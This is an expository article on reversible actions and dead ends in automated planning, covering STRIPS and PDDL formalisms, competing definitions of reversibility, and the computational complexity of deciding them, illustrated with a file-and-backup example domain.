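# Reversible actions and dead ends in automated planning

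## Planning tasks, state spaces and dead ends

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a sequence of actions before carrying it out. A program called a planner takes a formal description of a situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for actions that lead from the situation to the goal. Each action is listed with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes.

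The same information is enough to determine whether some later sequence of actions would undo a given action, and whether the goal has become permanently unreachable, a situation that planning researchers call a dead end. They first took an interest in both questions because a planner wastes time exploring situations that cannot lead to the goal. People who build software agents have a more pressing reason, because a program with permission to delete files or restart servers can do damage that it cannot repair.

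### States, actions and plans

Most of the theory uses STRIPS, a notation that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971. A STRIPS task consists of a set of facts, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is simply the set of facts that are true at some moment, and any fact outside the set is false. Each action *a* has three sets of facts attached to it: its preconditions pre(*a*), its add list add(*a*) and its delete list del(*a*). The action is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains all the preconditions, and applying it produces the state

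*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

Applying an action removes the facts it deletes, then inserts the facts it adds, and leaves all other facts unchanged. Some papers, including *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001), add first and delete afterwards. The order matters only if an action adds and deletes the same fact. The goal is also a set of facts, and a plan is a sequence of applicable actions that ends in a state containing all of them. If the initial state already contains the goal, the empty sequence is a plan.

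A domain with two facts, "file" and "backup", shows how this works. It has three actions:

| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| make-backup | file | backup | nothing |
| delete-file | file | nothing | file |
| restore | backup | file | nothing |

Two facts allow four states. The state space consists of these states and the actions that lead from one to another. From the state with only the file, make-backup leads to the state with both the file and the backup, and delete-file leads to the empty state. From the state with both, delete-file leads to the state with only the backup, while make-backup and restore are applicable but change nothing. From the state with only the backup, restore leads back to the state with both. No action leaves the empty state, because every action needs a fact that is missing there.

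Now let the goal be "file". Two states already satisfy it, and the backup-only state is one step away from doing so. The empty state is the only dead end in this task.

Definitions of a dead end differ on whether the state must be reachable from the initial state. Hoffmann and Nebel require this, while Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Search and Learn*, require only that no plan starts from the state. If the task began with only the backup, the empty state would be unreachable because no action deletes a backup, so it would no longer be a dead end under the narrower definition. The wider definition is easier to work with because it can be applied to a state without first checking whether that state is reachable.

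That check is difficult in larger tasks because STRIPS allows many states that are physically impossible. Helmert's *The Fast Downward Planning System* gives a delivery example with two parcels, three cars and a truck. Its STRIPS version uses 35 facts, such as "parcel 1 is at location A", which allow about 34 billion states. Only 11,616 of those states give each parcel and vehicle exactly one position. Whether an action must also be reversible in the other states matters a good deal to the definitions of reversibility.

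### PDDL and grounding

Nobody writes out thousands of facts by hand. Planning researchers use the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, which a committee designed for a 1998 planning competition. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, the manual for that first version, describe its purpose as expressing the "physics" of a domain: what predicates there are, what actions are possible and what effects they have. They deliberately left out any advice on how to find a plan. A PDDL task usually comes in two files. The domain file holds the predicates and actions, and the problem file holds the objects, the initial state and the goal. The file and backup domain looks like this:

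```
(define (domain documents)
  (:requirements :strips)
  (:predicates (file ?d) (backup ?d))
  (:action make-backup
    :parameters (?d)
    :precondition (file ?d)
    :effect (backup ?d))
  (:action delete-file
    :parameters (?d)
    :precondition (file ?d)
    :effect (not (file ?d)))
  (:action restore
    :parameters (?d)
    :precondition (backup ?d)
    :effect (file ?d)))

(define (problem keep-the-letter)
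  (:domain documents)
  (:objects letter)
  (:init (file letter))
  (:goal (file letter)))
```

The question mark marks a parameter, which is a slot for an object, and the facts negated with "not" in an effect form the delete list. An action with unfilled parameters is an action schema. Filling every parameter with an object produces a ground action, such as deleting the letter. Grounding replaces every schema with its ground actions. With a single document, grounding produces the two facts and three actions in the table.

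The word "backup" has no effect by itself. As the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains, predicates have no intrinsic meaning, and all that matters is which actions change them and which of them hold at the start. Without the restore action, the backup-only state would be a dead end and no action could undo a deletion. Conclusions about dead ends and irreversible actions therefore apply to the model. If the domain omits an action that exists in reality, or includes one that fails in practice, these conclusions can be wrong about the real system even when the reasoning is correct.

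*Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) states that most current planners ground a task before they search. This can take a lot of computation, because a schema with *k* parameters has up to *n*^*k* ground actions when there are *n* objects. On benchmark tasks that researchers had picked for being hard to ground, the paper reports averages from about 16,000 ground actions per task in the Depots domain to 678,000 in Agricola. Sometimes one can reason about the schema instead. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues) gives the example of loading a package into a truck, which unloading undoes for any truck, package and location.

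The number of states grows faster than the number of actions as documents are added. Ten documents give 20 facts, 30 ground actions and 4^10 = 1,048,576 states. Suppose the task starts with ten files and no backups, and the goal is to have all ten files. A plan exists from a state only if each document survives as a file, a backup or both, as it does in 3^10 = 59,049 states. The other 94 percent are dead ends, all reachable from the initial state.

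### How undoing an action relates to dead ends

An action is reversible in a state if, after it, some sequence of actions restores exactly that state. In the state with both file and backup, delete-file is reversible, because restore brings the file back. In the state with only the file it is irreversible. (The definitions differ mainly in which states they cover and in whether one fixed sequence must work for all of them.)

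An action that can be undone leads to a dead end only if it was applied in one. Suppose an action leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and some sequence of actions leads from *s′* back to *s*. If there is a plan from *s*, there is also one from *s′*: return to *s*, then follow the original plan. Med, Chrpa and colleagues, in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, also require that the starting state not be a dead end when they call reversible actions safe to apply. Therefore, if the goal is achievable at the start and every action is reversible in every state the task can lead to, the planner cannot reach a dead end, whichever actions it applies.

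The converse is false, as make-backup shows. Once a backup exists, no action deletes it, so no sequence of actions leads back to the state with only the file. Making a backup is therefore irreversible by the definition, but it is harmless. Preconditions and goals in STRIPS only require facts to be true, so if a state gains a fact and loses none, every plan that worked before still works. Daum, Torralba and colleagues found the same pattern in Movie, a benchmark domain, in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*. Its rewind-movie action adds the fact that the movie is rewound, which no action deletes. The only fact it deletes is that the counter stands at zero, and resetting the counter restores that fact. A test for exact reversibility would correctly classify rewind-movie as irreversible, but this has no practical importance.

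A second difference is that whether a state is a dead end depends on the goal, while reversibility doesn't. Suppose the goal becomes "there is no backup", which PDDL can express and standard techniques translate into plain STRIPS. The file-only state and the empty state now satisfy the goal, and the two states with a backup are dead ends. Deleting the file from the initial state used to lead to a dead end but now reaches the goal, while making a backup now leads to a dead end. The four states and the actions between them haven't changed, so what can be undone hasn't changed either.

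If the goal in the ten-document example mentions only the letter, an agent that deletes the other nine documents without backups destroys them permanently but does not enter a dead end, because the goal is as easy to reach as before. Dead-end detection protects only what the goal mentions. A reversibility check would catch the nine deletions, but it would also flag the first backup of each document, which is harmless.

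### Searching for a plan

Many planners search forward from the initial state. They work out which states the applicable actions lead to and continue from the most promising ones. To choose these, they use a heuristic, a function that gives each state a number, usually an estimate of its distance to the goal. A value of infinity marks the state as a dead end. For the goal "file", a perfect heuristic gives 0 to the two states with the file, 1 to the backup-only state and infinity to the empty state. Real heuristics are approximations, often computed by solving an easier version of the task, such as one in which actions never delete anything. For typical heuristics, every state valued at infinity is a dead end, but a state with a finite value may be one too.

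The effect of dead ends depends on the search method. FF, Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, repeatedly looks for the nearest state with a better heuristic value and commits to the actions that lead there, without ever backtracking. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that this method always finds a plan if the task has no dead ends. If there are dead ends, it may fail, in which case FF discards its progress and starts again with a slower search that keeps alternatives open. They also observed that the method often succeeds despite dead ends. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for this. It requires that every state along the way has at least one action that improves the heuristic value, and that no such action leads to a dead end. A greedy search then avoids dead ends, even if the task has many.

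A search that can return to untried alternatives can't get stuck in this way, but it can waste a lot of time. Every state reachable from a dead end is also a dead end. In the ten-document task, deleting one document without a backup leaves 4^9 = 262,144 combinations of the other nine, and a planner that doesn't detect the dead end may search all of them. Planners therefore benefit from tests that discard such states early. Steinmetz and Hoffmann point out that even solvable tasks often contain dead ends, for instance when resources such as fuel are limited.

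No known test for dead ends is both fast and complete on every task. Planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Storing one state takes little memory, but the number of states doubles with every additional fact.

So far, every action has had only one possible outcome. In fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, the current state is always known, but actions can have several possible outcomes. Probabilistic planning also gives each outcome a probability. In both, a solution is normally a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state.

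### Why agents need this, and what the evidence consists of

Concern about irreversible actions in working systems goes back at least to the 1990s. Daum and colleagues cite Williams and Nayak's 1997 description of a planner for autonomous spacecraft. The planner had to avoid irreversible actions in normal operation and reserve them for repairing failures. Daum and colleagues also cite cloud management, where adding a slave to a database server can require a restart that may overwrite properties the administrator cannot restore through the provider's interface.

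Evidence on how well planning methods handle such cases comes in several kinds. Theorems cover every task the notation can express, but a proof that a problem is hard in the worst case doesn't establish how hard the usual cases are. Surveys of benchmark domains show how common dead ends are in the problems researchers chose to write down, which may not resemble a company's servers. Experiments measure how many actions a program can classify, or how many states a detector discards, within a limit on time and memory. Detectors built with machine learning may go wrong on problems larger than those they were trained on. For example, Ståhlberg, Francès and Seipp, in *Learning Generalized Unsolvability Heuristics for Classical Planning*, learn formulas for a whole domain from small instances that a program has explored exhaustively. Other work deals with uncertain outcomes and with agents that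 must act before they have finished planning. Planning has also been tried on real command interfaces, where somebody must first describe correctly what each command does.

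## What it means for an action to be reversible

The action restore brings back a deleted file, but only if a backup exists, so whether delete-file counts as reversible depends on the definition. The simplest definitions require a single action that always undoes the original one. Later definitions allow longer sequences, exclude some states, or accept a result that differs slightly from the original state. In the formulas below, *a*(*s*) is the state that results from applying action *a* in state *s*, and *π*(*s*) is the state that results from applying the action sequence *π* in *s*.

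### Undoing one action with another

Koehler and Hoffmann, in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2000), define an inverse of an action *a* as an action *b* with these properties:

- pre(*b*) ⊆ (pre(*a*) ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*), so that *b* is applicable straight after *a*
- add(*b*) = del(*a*)
- del(*b*) = add(*a*)

One example comes from Gripper, a benchmark domain in which a robot carries balls between rooms. Moving from room A to room B requires the robot to be in A, adds the fact that it is in B, and deletes the fact that it is in A. Moving back to A reverses both effects.

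An action's inverse does not always undo it. By this definition, delete-file is an inverse of restore because its only precondition is that the file exists, which restore makes true, and it deletes exactly that fact. But if the file already existed, restore changes nothing, and deleting the file afterwards leads to a different state from the original. Koehler and Hoffmann therefore also require that *a* delete only facts in its precondition, and that the facts it adds be false in every reachable state where it is applicable. Every listed effect of *a* then changes the state, and *b*(*a*(*s*)) = *s*. Moving in Gripper meets these conditions because the robot is never in two rooms at once.

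*Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (Hoffmann, 2005) calls an action invertible if it has an inverse and meets slightly stricter versions of these conditions. Each fact the action adds must be inconsistent with one of its preconditions, meaning that no reachable state contains both.

None of the three actions in the file and backup domain is invertible. Make-backup has no inverse because no action deletes a backup. Restore has no inverse because a file and its backup can exist together. Restore adds exactly the fact that delete-file deletes, but it isn't an inverse of delete-file because it needs a backup, which the precondition of delete-file doesn't guarantee.

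The test can miss actions that are easy to undo. Suppose the task starts with only the backup. The only reachable states are then the backup alone and the file with its backup. Restore leads from the first state to the second and delete-file leads back, yet neither action passes the test. Hoffmann points out that this can happen because the conditions compare lists of facts and do not account for what else must be true whenever an action is applicable.

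He also defines a weaker property. An action *a* is at least invertible if some action *b* satisfies

- pre(*b*) ⊆ (pre(*a*) ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*)
- add(*b*) ⊇ del(*a*)
- every fact in del(*b*) is inconsistent with some fact in pre(*a*)

Here *b* adds back everything that *a* deleted and removes nothing that was true before, so *b*(*a*(*s*)) ⊇ *s*. Hoffmann illustrates this with a vehicle whose move action also records that it has visited the destination. Driving back returns the vehicle but doesn't erase the record. Make-backup also qualifies. It deletes nothing, so any action that is applicable afterwards and deletes nothing, such as restore, can serve as *b*.

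Some actions, such as making a first backup, are irreversible but harmless. Another example is inflating a wheel in Tireworld, a domain about changing wheels. This deletes the fact that the wheel is not inflated, and no action can deflate it. But neither the goal nor any other action requires a flat wheel, and no action deletes the fact that the wheel is inflated. Hoffmann proved that a solvable task has no dead ends if each of its actions is either at least invertible or harmless in this way.

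### Reverse plans

In *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, Thomas Eiter, Esra Erdem and Wolfgang Faber study reversal as a way to recover from errors. An agent carrying out a plan notices that the world isn't as expected, works out which step went wrong and wants to go back to that point. In their example, a shopper who has taken the wrong, more expensive milk can return it, take the right one and carry on with her list if she notices in time.

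A reversal may take several actions, and it may undo several. A sequence *π* is a reverse plan for a sequence *σ* if, whenever *σ* leads from a state *s* to a state *s′*, *π* leads from *s′* back to *s*. In one example, an agent can throw blocks, which is inaccurate, or carry them, which is reliable. After the agent has thrown, carried, thrown and again carried the same block, a single carry returns it to where it started, regardless of where the throws landed.

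A sequence can even have a reverse plan when none of its actions has one. One example is delete-file followed by restore. Delete-file has no reverse plan that works in every state, because the file can't be recovered without a backup. Restore has none either, as the next paragraph shows. But the two can be carried out in succession only if both the file and the backup exist at the start, and they leave both in place, so the reverse plan is to do nothing.

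In *On Reversing Actions* (2007), Eiter, Erdem and Faber stress that reversing an action differs from ordinary planning because the state to return to is in general unknown. An ordinary planner starts from one given state, but a reverse plan has to work for every state in which the agent might have begun. If an agent has just applied restore, both the file and the backup now exist, and the file may or may not have existed before. No fixed sequence of actions can lead from the present state to both possible earlier states, so restore has no reverse plan.

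Conditions can narrow the set of states a reverse plan has to cover. In their first paper, Eiter and colleagues attach a condition to the state reached after the action sequence. Restore is then a reverse plan for delete-file if a backup exists, which the agent can still check after the deletion. Such a condition doesn't help reverse restore itself, because the state afterwards is the same whether or not the file was missing before. *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2008) also allows conditions on the earlier state, so delete-file is a reverse plan for restore if the file was missing before.

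### Returning from each state separately

One can also require only some way back from each state, rather than one fixed sequence that works for all of them. Daum and colleagues call an action undoable if it is reversible in every reachable state where it is applicable, and universally undoable if this also holds for unreachable states.

Their example of an action that no single action undoes is "fly" in ZenoTravel, a domain about aircraft that use fuel. Flying from city 1 to city 2 lowers the fuel level by one. Flying straight back would lower it again, and would be impossible if the tank were empty. Restoring the original state takes three actions: refueling in city 2, flying to city 1 and refueling there. The aircraft has then made two flights and refueled twice, but the definition compares only the facts in the model, which do not include the cost of fuel.

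Including unreachable states can change whether an action counts as reversible. In Barman, a domain about mixing drinks, a hand can put down a container and grasp it again. STRIPS also allows a state in which the container is both in the hand and on the table. Putting it down from there and grasping it again leaves it only in the hand, so the original state is not restored. Putting down a container is therefore undoable but not universally undoable. Daum and colleagues describe "fly" as universally undoable, but this too holds only if impossible states are excluded. If an aircraft is in both cities at once, the three steps leave it in only one of them.

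The file and backup domain has no impossible states, but which actions are undoable still depends on the initial state. If the task starts with only the file, all four states are reachable and only restore is undoable. If it starts with only the backup, all three actions are undoable, because every reachable state has a backup.

Daum and colleagues also generalize the idea behind at-least-invertible actions to longer sequences. An action is rectifiable in *s* if some sequence *π* satisfies

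*π*(*a*(*s*)) ⊇ *s*.

Make-backup is rectifiable in every state. Extra facts never invalidate a STRIPS plan, so a rectifiable action can't turn a solvable situation into a dead end. This still holds for the goal "there is no backup". Make-backup then leads to a dead end, but it is no longer rectifiable in the state where only the file exists, because the usual translation into STRIPS adds a fact, "no-backup", that make-backup deletes and no action restores.

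An action that is not reversible in some states may still be reversible in others. Daum and colleagues speak of partial undoability or rectifiability, and look for the largest set of states in which the property holds. For delete-file, that set contains only the state with both the file and the backup.

### Which states, and one plan or many

Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, brought these notions into one framework. Let *S* be any set of states. An action *a* is *S*-reversible if

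for every *s* in *S* where *a* is applicable, there is a *π* such that *π*(*a*(*s*)) = *s*.

It is uniformly *S*-reversible if

there is a *π* such that, for every *s* in *S* where *a* is applicable, *π*(*a*(*s*)) = *s*.

The plain and uniform versions differ only in the order of "for every *s*" and "there is a *π*". In the plain version, the sequence that reverses the action may depend on the state, while the uniform version requires one sequence that works for every state, as with the reverse plans of Eiter and colleagues.

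φ-reversibility is the case where a formula φ describes the set *S*. An action is universally reversible if it is reversible when *S* is the set of all states, and Daum and colleagues call it undoable if it is reversible when *S* is the set of reachable states. An action is φ-irreversible if there is no way back from any state that satisfies φ and allows the action, and universally irreversible if there is no way back from any state that allows it. "Not reversible" is much weaker than "irreversible", because an action fails to be universally reversible if even one state that allows it has no way back.

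The three actions of the file and backup domain come out as follows.

| Notion | make-backup | delete-file | restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible | no | no | no |
| At least invertible | yes | no | yes |
| Universally rectifiable | yes | no | yes |
| Universally reversible | no | no | yes |
| Universally and uniformly reversible | no | no | no |
| φ-reversible, φ = "backup" | yes | yes | yes |
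| Uniformly φ-reversible, φ = "backup" | yes, by doing nothing | yes, by restore | no |
| Universally irreversible | no | no | no |

Make-backup is not universally irreversible, because if a backup already exists, making another changes nothing and there is nothing to undo. Restore shows why the order of the quantifiers matters. It can always be undone, either by doing nothing or by deleting the file, but no single sequence of actions works in both cases. We can still split the states into those with the file and those without it, and find one reverse plan for each group. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak) describes this way of building universal reversibility from uniformly reversible cases.

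In practice, undoing an action may require many different sequences, depending on the state. Daum and colleagues give the example of switching off an instrument on a satellite. Switching it on again loses its calibration, so the satellite has to turn to a calibration target and then back to where it was pointing. The turning actions needed depend on that original direction. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) makes a similar distinction for actions with several possible outcomes, but uses a policy instead of a sequence. Reversibility is then uniform if one policy works for all states.

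Universal uniform reversibility is the strictest combination. Chrpa and colleagues characterize it for states described by variables that each have one of several possible values, such as a truck's position, and for actions whose preconditions mention every variable they change. Such an action is universally and uniformly reversible exactly when it has a reverse plan that involves only the variables in its precondition. A fixed plan that needed or set any other variable would fail in some state where that variable had a different value.

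Suppose one-way roads lead from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. Driving from A to B and returning through C both involve only the truck's position, so driving from A to B is universally and uniformly reversible. If no route led back to A, it would be universally irreversible. Now suppose each place has room for only one truck. The truck can then return only if C is free, which isn't a precondition for driving from A to B. The action is still uniformly φ-reversible, with φ requiring C to be free.

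In plain STRIPS, the corresponding theorem rules out any action that adds a fact it doesn't require, because afterwards one can't tell whether the fact was already true. Restore has no reverse plan for the same reason. Even moving between rooms in Gripper is ruled out, because the theorem also covers impossible states in which the robot is in both rooms. The move becomes uniformly φ-reversible when φ restricts the states to those with the robot in exactly one room. A negative result for universal reversibility may therefore come from states that could never occur.

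### When the whole task is reversible

A task is reversible if the initial state can be reached from every reachable state. Daum and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when every action is undoable.

Suppose first that the task is reversible. Let *s* be a reachable state and *a* an action applicable in it. The state *a*(*s*) is reachable too, so some sequence of actions leads from it to the initial state. Since *s* is reachable, a second sequence leads from the initial state to *s*. Carrying out the first sequence and then the second undoes *a*.

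If every action is undoable and the actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ lead from the initial state to *s*, then undoing them in reverse order leads from *s* back to the initial state. Each step restores the state before the corresponding action.

The proof only joins sequences together, so it holds for every STRIPS task. Implications of this kind follow from the definitions alone, but determining whether a particular action meets a definition requires finding the sequences that undo it or proving that there are none, which in general is as hard as planning itself.

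### Action schemas and hierarchies of tasks

These definitions apply to ground actions, and a domain with many objects has many of them. In a 2026 paper on lifted planning, Morak and colleagues extend the definitions to action schemas. A schema is φ-reversible if, for every finite set of objects and every state that satisfies φ, each of the schema's ground actions is reversible. For loading a package into a truck, φ can be the condition that every package is in exactly one place.

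Uniformity is harder to carry over, because "unload" undoes "load" only with the right parameters. Morak and colleagues therefore fix how the parameters of the undoing actions relate to those of the original. For example, loading package *p* into truck *t* at location *l* is undone by unloading *p* from *t* at *l*. The undoing actions may also have parameters that the original lacks. Driving from *x* to *y* might be undone by driving from *y* to *z* and then from *z* to *x*. The choice of *z* can depend on *x* and *y* but not on the state, because otherwise the same ground action would have different reverse plans in different states.

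As written, the paper's definition of uniformity covers only the states in which the ground action is reversible, so it has to be combined with φ-reversibility. Otherwise delete-file would count as universally and uniformly reversible, because restore undoes it in every state where it can be undone. This would contradict the paper's theorems.

Morak and colleagues prove that an action schema is universally uniformly reversible exactly when one of its ground actions is, provided that different parameters stand for different objects. Checking one ground action is therefore enough for every possible set of objects.

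Another extension from 2026 concerns hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, in which the planner receives a list of tasks to carry out. Some are ordinary actions, called primitive tasks. Others are compound tasks, which the planner replaces with smaller tasks according to rules called methods. In the version that Med, Yousefi and colleagues analyse in *Reversibility and Reachability in HTN Planning*, the planner always works on the first task on the list. Even if a backup exists, it can apply restore only if that action is already on the list or a method puts it there.

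Undoing a step therefore means restoring both the state and the list of remaining tasks. Suppose the file and its backup exist and the list is "delete-file, restore". Carrying out both tasks brings back the file but leaves the list empty. Med and colleagues call delete-file state-focused reversible here because only the state is restored.

Now suppose the list is "delete-file, tidy", where "tidy" is a compound task that a method replaces with "restore, delete-file, tidy". After the deletion, the planner applies the method and carries out restore. This brings back both the file and the original list, so delete-file is fully reversible here. If the method instead replaced "tidy" with "delete-file, tidy", applying it would bring back the list but not the file, so delete-file would be task-network-focused reversible.

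Methods can also be reversible or irreversible. Applying a method does not change the state, but it commits the planner to a particular way of carrying out a task. Med and colleagues argue that such commitments make replanning more demanding than in classical planning.

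## How hard it is to decide reversibility

To find out whether an action is reversible in one known state, a program can apply the action and ask a planner for a way back. For φ-reversibility, there may be up to 2^*n* states to check in a domain with *n* facts. Morak and colleagues nevertheless proved in 2020 that deciding φ-reversibility is PSPACE-complete, just like deciding whether a task has a plan, so by the usual measure it isn't much harder than planning.

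Deciding reversibility is no harder than planning in terms of memory, because a program can check the states one at a time. It skips the states that don't satisfy φ or don't allow the action, and solves one planning problem for each of the others. This may take exponential time, but the program can reuse the same memory for every state.

### Turning a planning task into a reversibility question

To see why it is no easier either, take any planning task and suppose we want to know whether it has a plan. We can build a new domain in which a certain action is reversible exactly when the plan exists. Med, Morak and colleagues (2025), in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, give a version of this construction that uses variables with several values. Every variable gets the extra value "undefined", and the domain gets two extra actions:

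- start requires every variable to be undefined, and gives each one its value in the task's initial state
- end requires the goal, and makes every variable undefined again

Undoing start means returning to the state in which everything is undefined. Only end makes a variable undefined, and end requires the goal. So if start is reversible, some sequence of the original actions leads from the initial state to the goal, which means the task has a plan. Conversely, if the task has a plan, following it and then applying end undoes start.

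In the file and backup domain, suppose the task begins with only the backup and the goal is "file". After `start`, `restore` achieves the goal and `end` leads back to the undefined state, so `start` is reversible. If the task begins with neither file nor backup, no action is applicable after `start`, so `start` is irreversible.

The new domain is barely larger than the old one, so a fast test for reversibility would also give us a fast test for whether a plan exists. The start action is applicable in only one state, so its reversibility is the same whether we ask about that state or every state where it applies, and whether or not one reverse plan has to work for all of them. Universal and uniform reversibility are therefore also at least as hard to decide as whether a plan exists.

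Deciding reversibility is hard partly because reverse plans can be extremely long. For example, a 50-bit counter that can only count up and returns to zero after its highest value can be modeled with 51 actions, one for each bit that can change from 0 to 1 and one for the return to zero. Every action is reversible, but undoing a single step takes 2^50 − 1 further steps, about 1.1 quadrillion, which would take more than 35 years at a million steps per second.

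### Short reverse plans

An agent has little use for a very long reverse plan, so we might accept only reverse plans whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the domain. For ordinary planning, such a limit lowers the complexity to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly. Morak and colleagues showed that reversibility remains harder than planning under the same limit.

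The reason is that a reverse plan may work for only one state, while the plain version of φ-reversibility requires that for every state there is a short plan. Problems of this form belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and adds one alternation between "for every" and "there is" at each level. One can translate any statement of the form "for every *X* there is a *Y* such that ψ(*X*, *Y*)" into a reversibility question, where *X* and *Y* are lists of truth values and ψ is a logical formula. The state before the action contains the values of *X*. Later actions set values for *Y*, check ψ and restore the original state only if ψ is true. The action is then reversible in all the starting states exactly when the statement is true.

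Uniform reversibility swaps the order of the quantifiers. In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set Programming with Quantifiers*, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2022) describe such quantifier alternation as a natural part of the problem. The exact complexity of the uniform case is open. Med and colleagues describe it as at least as hard as UNIQUESAT, the problem of deciding whether exactly one assignment of truth values satisfies a formula, but seemingly not hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

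The connection with UNIQUESAT comes from actions that destroy information. Suppose an action deletes the facts *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, and other actions can add them back one by one. If two different combinations of these facts satisfy φ, the action leads from both to the same state, and no fixed sequence can restore both. If exactly one combination does, the sequence that adds back its facts is a reverse plan. (A complete reduction also has to deal with formulas that no combination satisfies.)

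The uniform case is probably not much harder than this. A STRIPS action adds and deletes the same facts in every state, so to check a fixed sequence we only need to know which facts must be true or false whenever φ and the action's precondition hold. A program can work this out beforehand with at most two satisfiability tests per fact, then look for one short sequence, which is an NP problem. If a problem solvable this way were hard for the second level, all the higher levels of the hierarchy would collapse into that level, which complexity theorists consider unlikely.

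Med and colleagues also note that the 2020 paper gave no upper bound for uniform φ-reversibility when reverse plans can have any length. The same reasoning gives one, because while searching for the sequence, the program only has to store which facts it has set so far and whether it made them true or false. This takes only polynomial memory, so this problem is also PSPACE-complete.

### When the precondition is enough

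Chrpa and colleagues found a case that is often much easier. If an action's precondition mentions every variable the action changes, universal uniform reversibility depends only on the variables in the precondition. We can therefore drop the other variables, which leaves a smaller state space called a projection. The precondition fixes the value of every remaining variable, so the action is applicable in just one state of the projection. We then look for a path back to that state using only actions that mention none of the dropped variables.

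The truck drives on one-way roads from A to B, B to C and C to A, and there are now 20 packages, each at one of the three places or in the truck. The full state space has 3 × 4^20 states, about 3.3 trillion. Driving from A to B involves only the truck's position, so the projection has three states. Driving from B through C to A is a reverse plan wherever the packages are.

A projection can also prove that an action is universally irreversible. For this test we keep all the actions but ignore their preconditions and effects on the dropped variables. Every sequence of actions in the full model then has a counterpart in the projection, so if the projection has no path back, the full model has none either, whichever state the action was applied in. For example, if we remove the road from C to A, the projection has no path back.

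Sometimes neither test gives an answer, as with delete-file. Its precondition mentions only the file, so the projection has two states, one with the file and one without. Restore mentions the backup, so we can't use it in the test for reversibility, and delete-file fails that test. The test for irreversibility drops restore's requirement for a backup, so restore leads straight back to the state with the file, and this test proves nothing either. Neither test should succeed here, because whether we can undo the deletion depends on the backup. If the domain had no restore action, nothing could create a file, and the projection would prove delete-file universally irreversible.

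If we add "backup" to the precondition of delete-file, the projection for deleting one document has only four states, however many documents there are. Restore mentions only the two remaining variables and leads straight back to the state before the deletion, so the modified action is universally and uniformly reversible. Chrpa and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the original action being uniformly φ-reversible, where φ is the strengthened precondition. We can therefore test a guess about when an action is reversible by adding the guessed condition to its precondition and running the test on the modified action.

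The test takes little computation only if the precondition is short, because a projection onto *k* yes-or-no variables has 2^*k* states. In the reduction from planning, the precondition of the action start includes every variable, so the projection is the entire state space and universal uniform reversibility is still PSPACE-complete in the worst case. But Chrpa and colleagues point out that universally uniformly reversible actions are common in existing domains, such as loading and unloading packages or moving blocks.

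### Action schemas and hierarchies of tasks

The definition of φ-reversibility for an action schema covers every finite set of objects, and φ may be any sentence of first-order logic, which can include quantifiers such as "for every package". Morak and colleagues show in their 2026 paper on lifted planning that no algorithm can decide in general whether an action schema is φ-reversible. The proof uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary first-order sentence is true in some finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects together with the facts that hold for them.

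Suppose an action deletes a new fact, "flag", that no action can restore, and let φ be a first-order sentence combined with "flag". If the sentence is true in some finite structure, the action is applicable there and irreversible. If there is no such structure, φ covers no states, and the action counts as φ-reversible. An algorithm for φ-reversibility would therefore decide whether a first-order sentence is true in some finite structure, a problem that Trakhtenbrot proved undecidable. The difficulty comes from φ, since the action only deletes one fact.

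With a fixed set of objects, the problem becomes decidable but is ExpSpace-complete, so it can require exponential memory. Grounding may produce exponentially many actions, and the propositional test then needs memory polynomial in that larger number. The start and end actions again show that the problem is no easier than planning, which is ExpSpace-complete for schemas. If we limit schemas and predicates to a constant number of parameters, grounding produces only polynomially many actions and the problem is back in PSPACE.

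Universal uniform reversibility avoids these difficulties because one ground action represents the whole schema. It is enough to create one object for each parameter and run the propositional test. Three objects are enough for a schema that loads a package into a truck at a location. Morak and colleagues conclude that the problem is PSPACE-complete, or NP-complete if reverse plans must have polynomial length.

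HTN planning is harder. Deciding whether a plan exists is EXPTIME-complete when the planner must always work on the first task on its list, so every algorithm takes exponential time on some inputs. (Requiring guaranteed reversal of actions with uncertain outcomes also raises the complexity to EXPTIME.) Med and colleagues prove that deciding reversibility is also EXPTIME-complete if the planner may both execute primitive tasks and apply methods. This holds for restoring the list of tasks, with or without the state, and for restoring only the state after a primitive task. They list the situations explicitly instead of describing them with a formula, so the difficulty doesn't come from the number of situations.

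The reduction adds a start task, a goal task and a compound task called reset. The start task leads from a state containing only the new fact "done" to the initial state. The goal task requires the goal and leads back to "done". The task list is "start, original tasks, goal task, reset", and the only method for reset replaces it with this whole list. Only reset can put start back on the list, and reset comes last, so the planner must first complete the original tasks and the goal task, which means solving the original problem.

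Med and colleagues also found easy variants. If the planner may only execute primitive tasks, each step shortens the list, so the planner can never undo a primitive task's effect on the list. If the planner may only apply methods, it can't change the state, but it may be able to restore the list. A method replaces a task with a sequence of tasks, just as a rule in a context-free grammar replaces a symbol with a sequence of symbols. A standard parsing algorithm can therefore decide in polynomial time whether the planner can restore the original list.

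### Deciding whether there are dead ends

A state is a dead end exactly when no plan leads from it to the goal, so recognizing one means solving the planning problem and reversing the answer. Any problem solvable with polynomial memory is still solvable with polynomial memory when "yes" and "no" are swapped. Recognizing a dead end is therefore PSPACE-complete, like planning itself.

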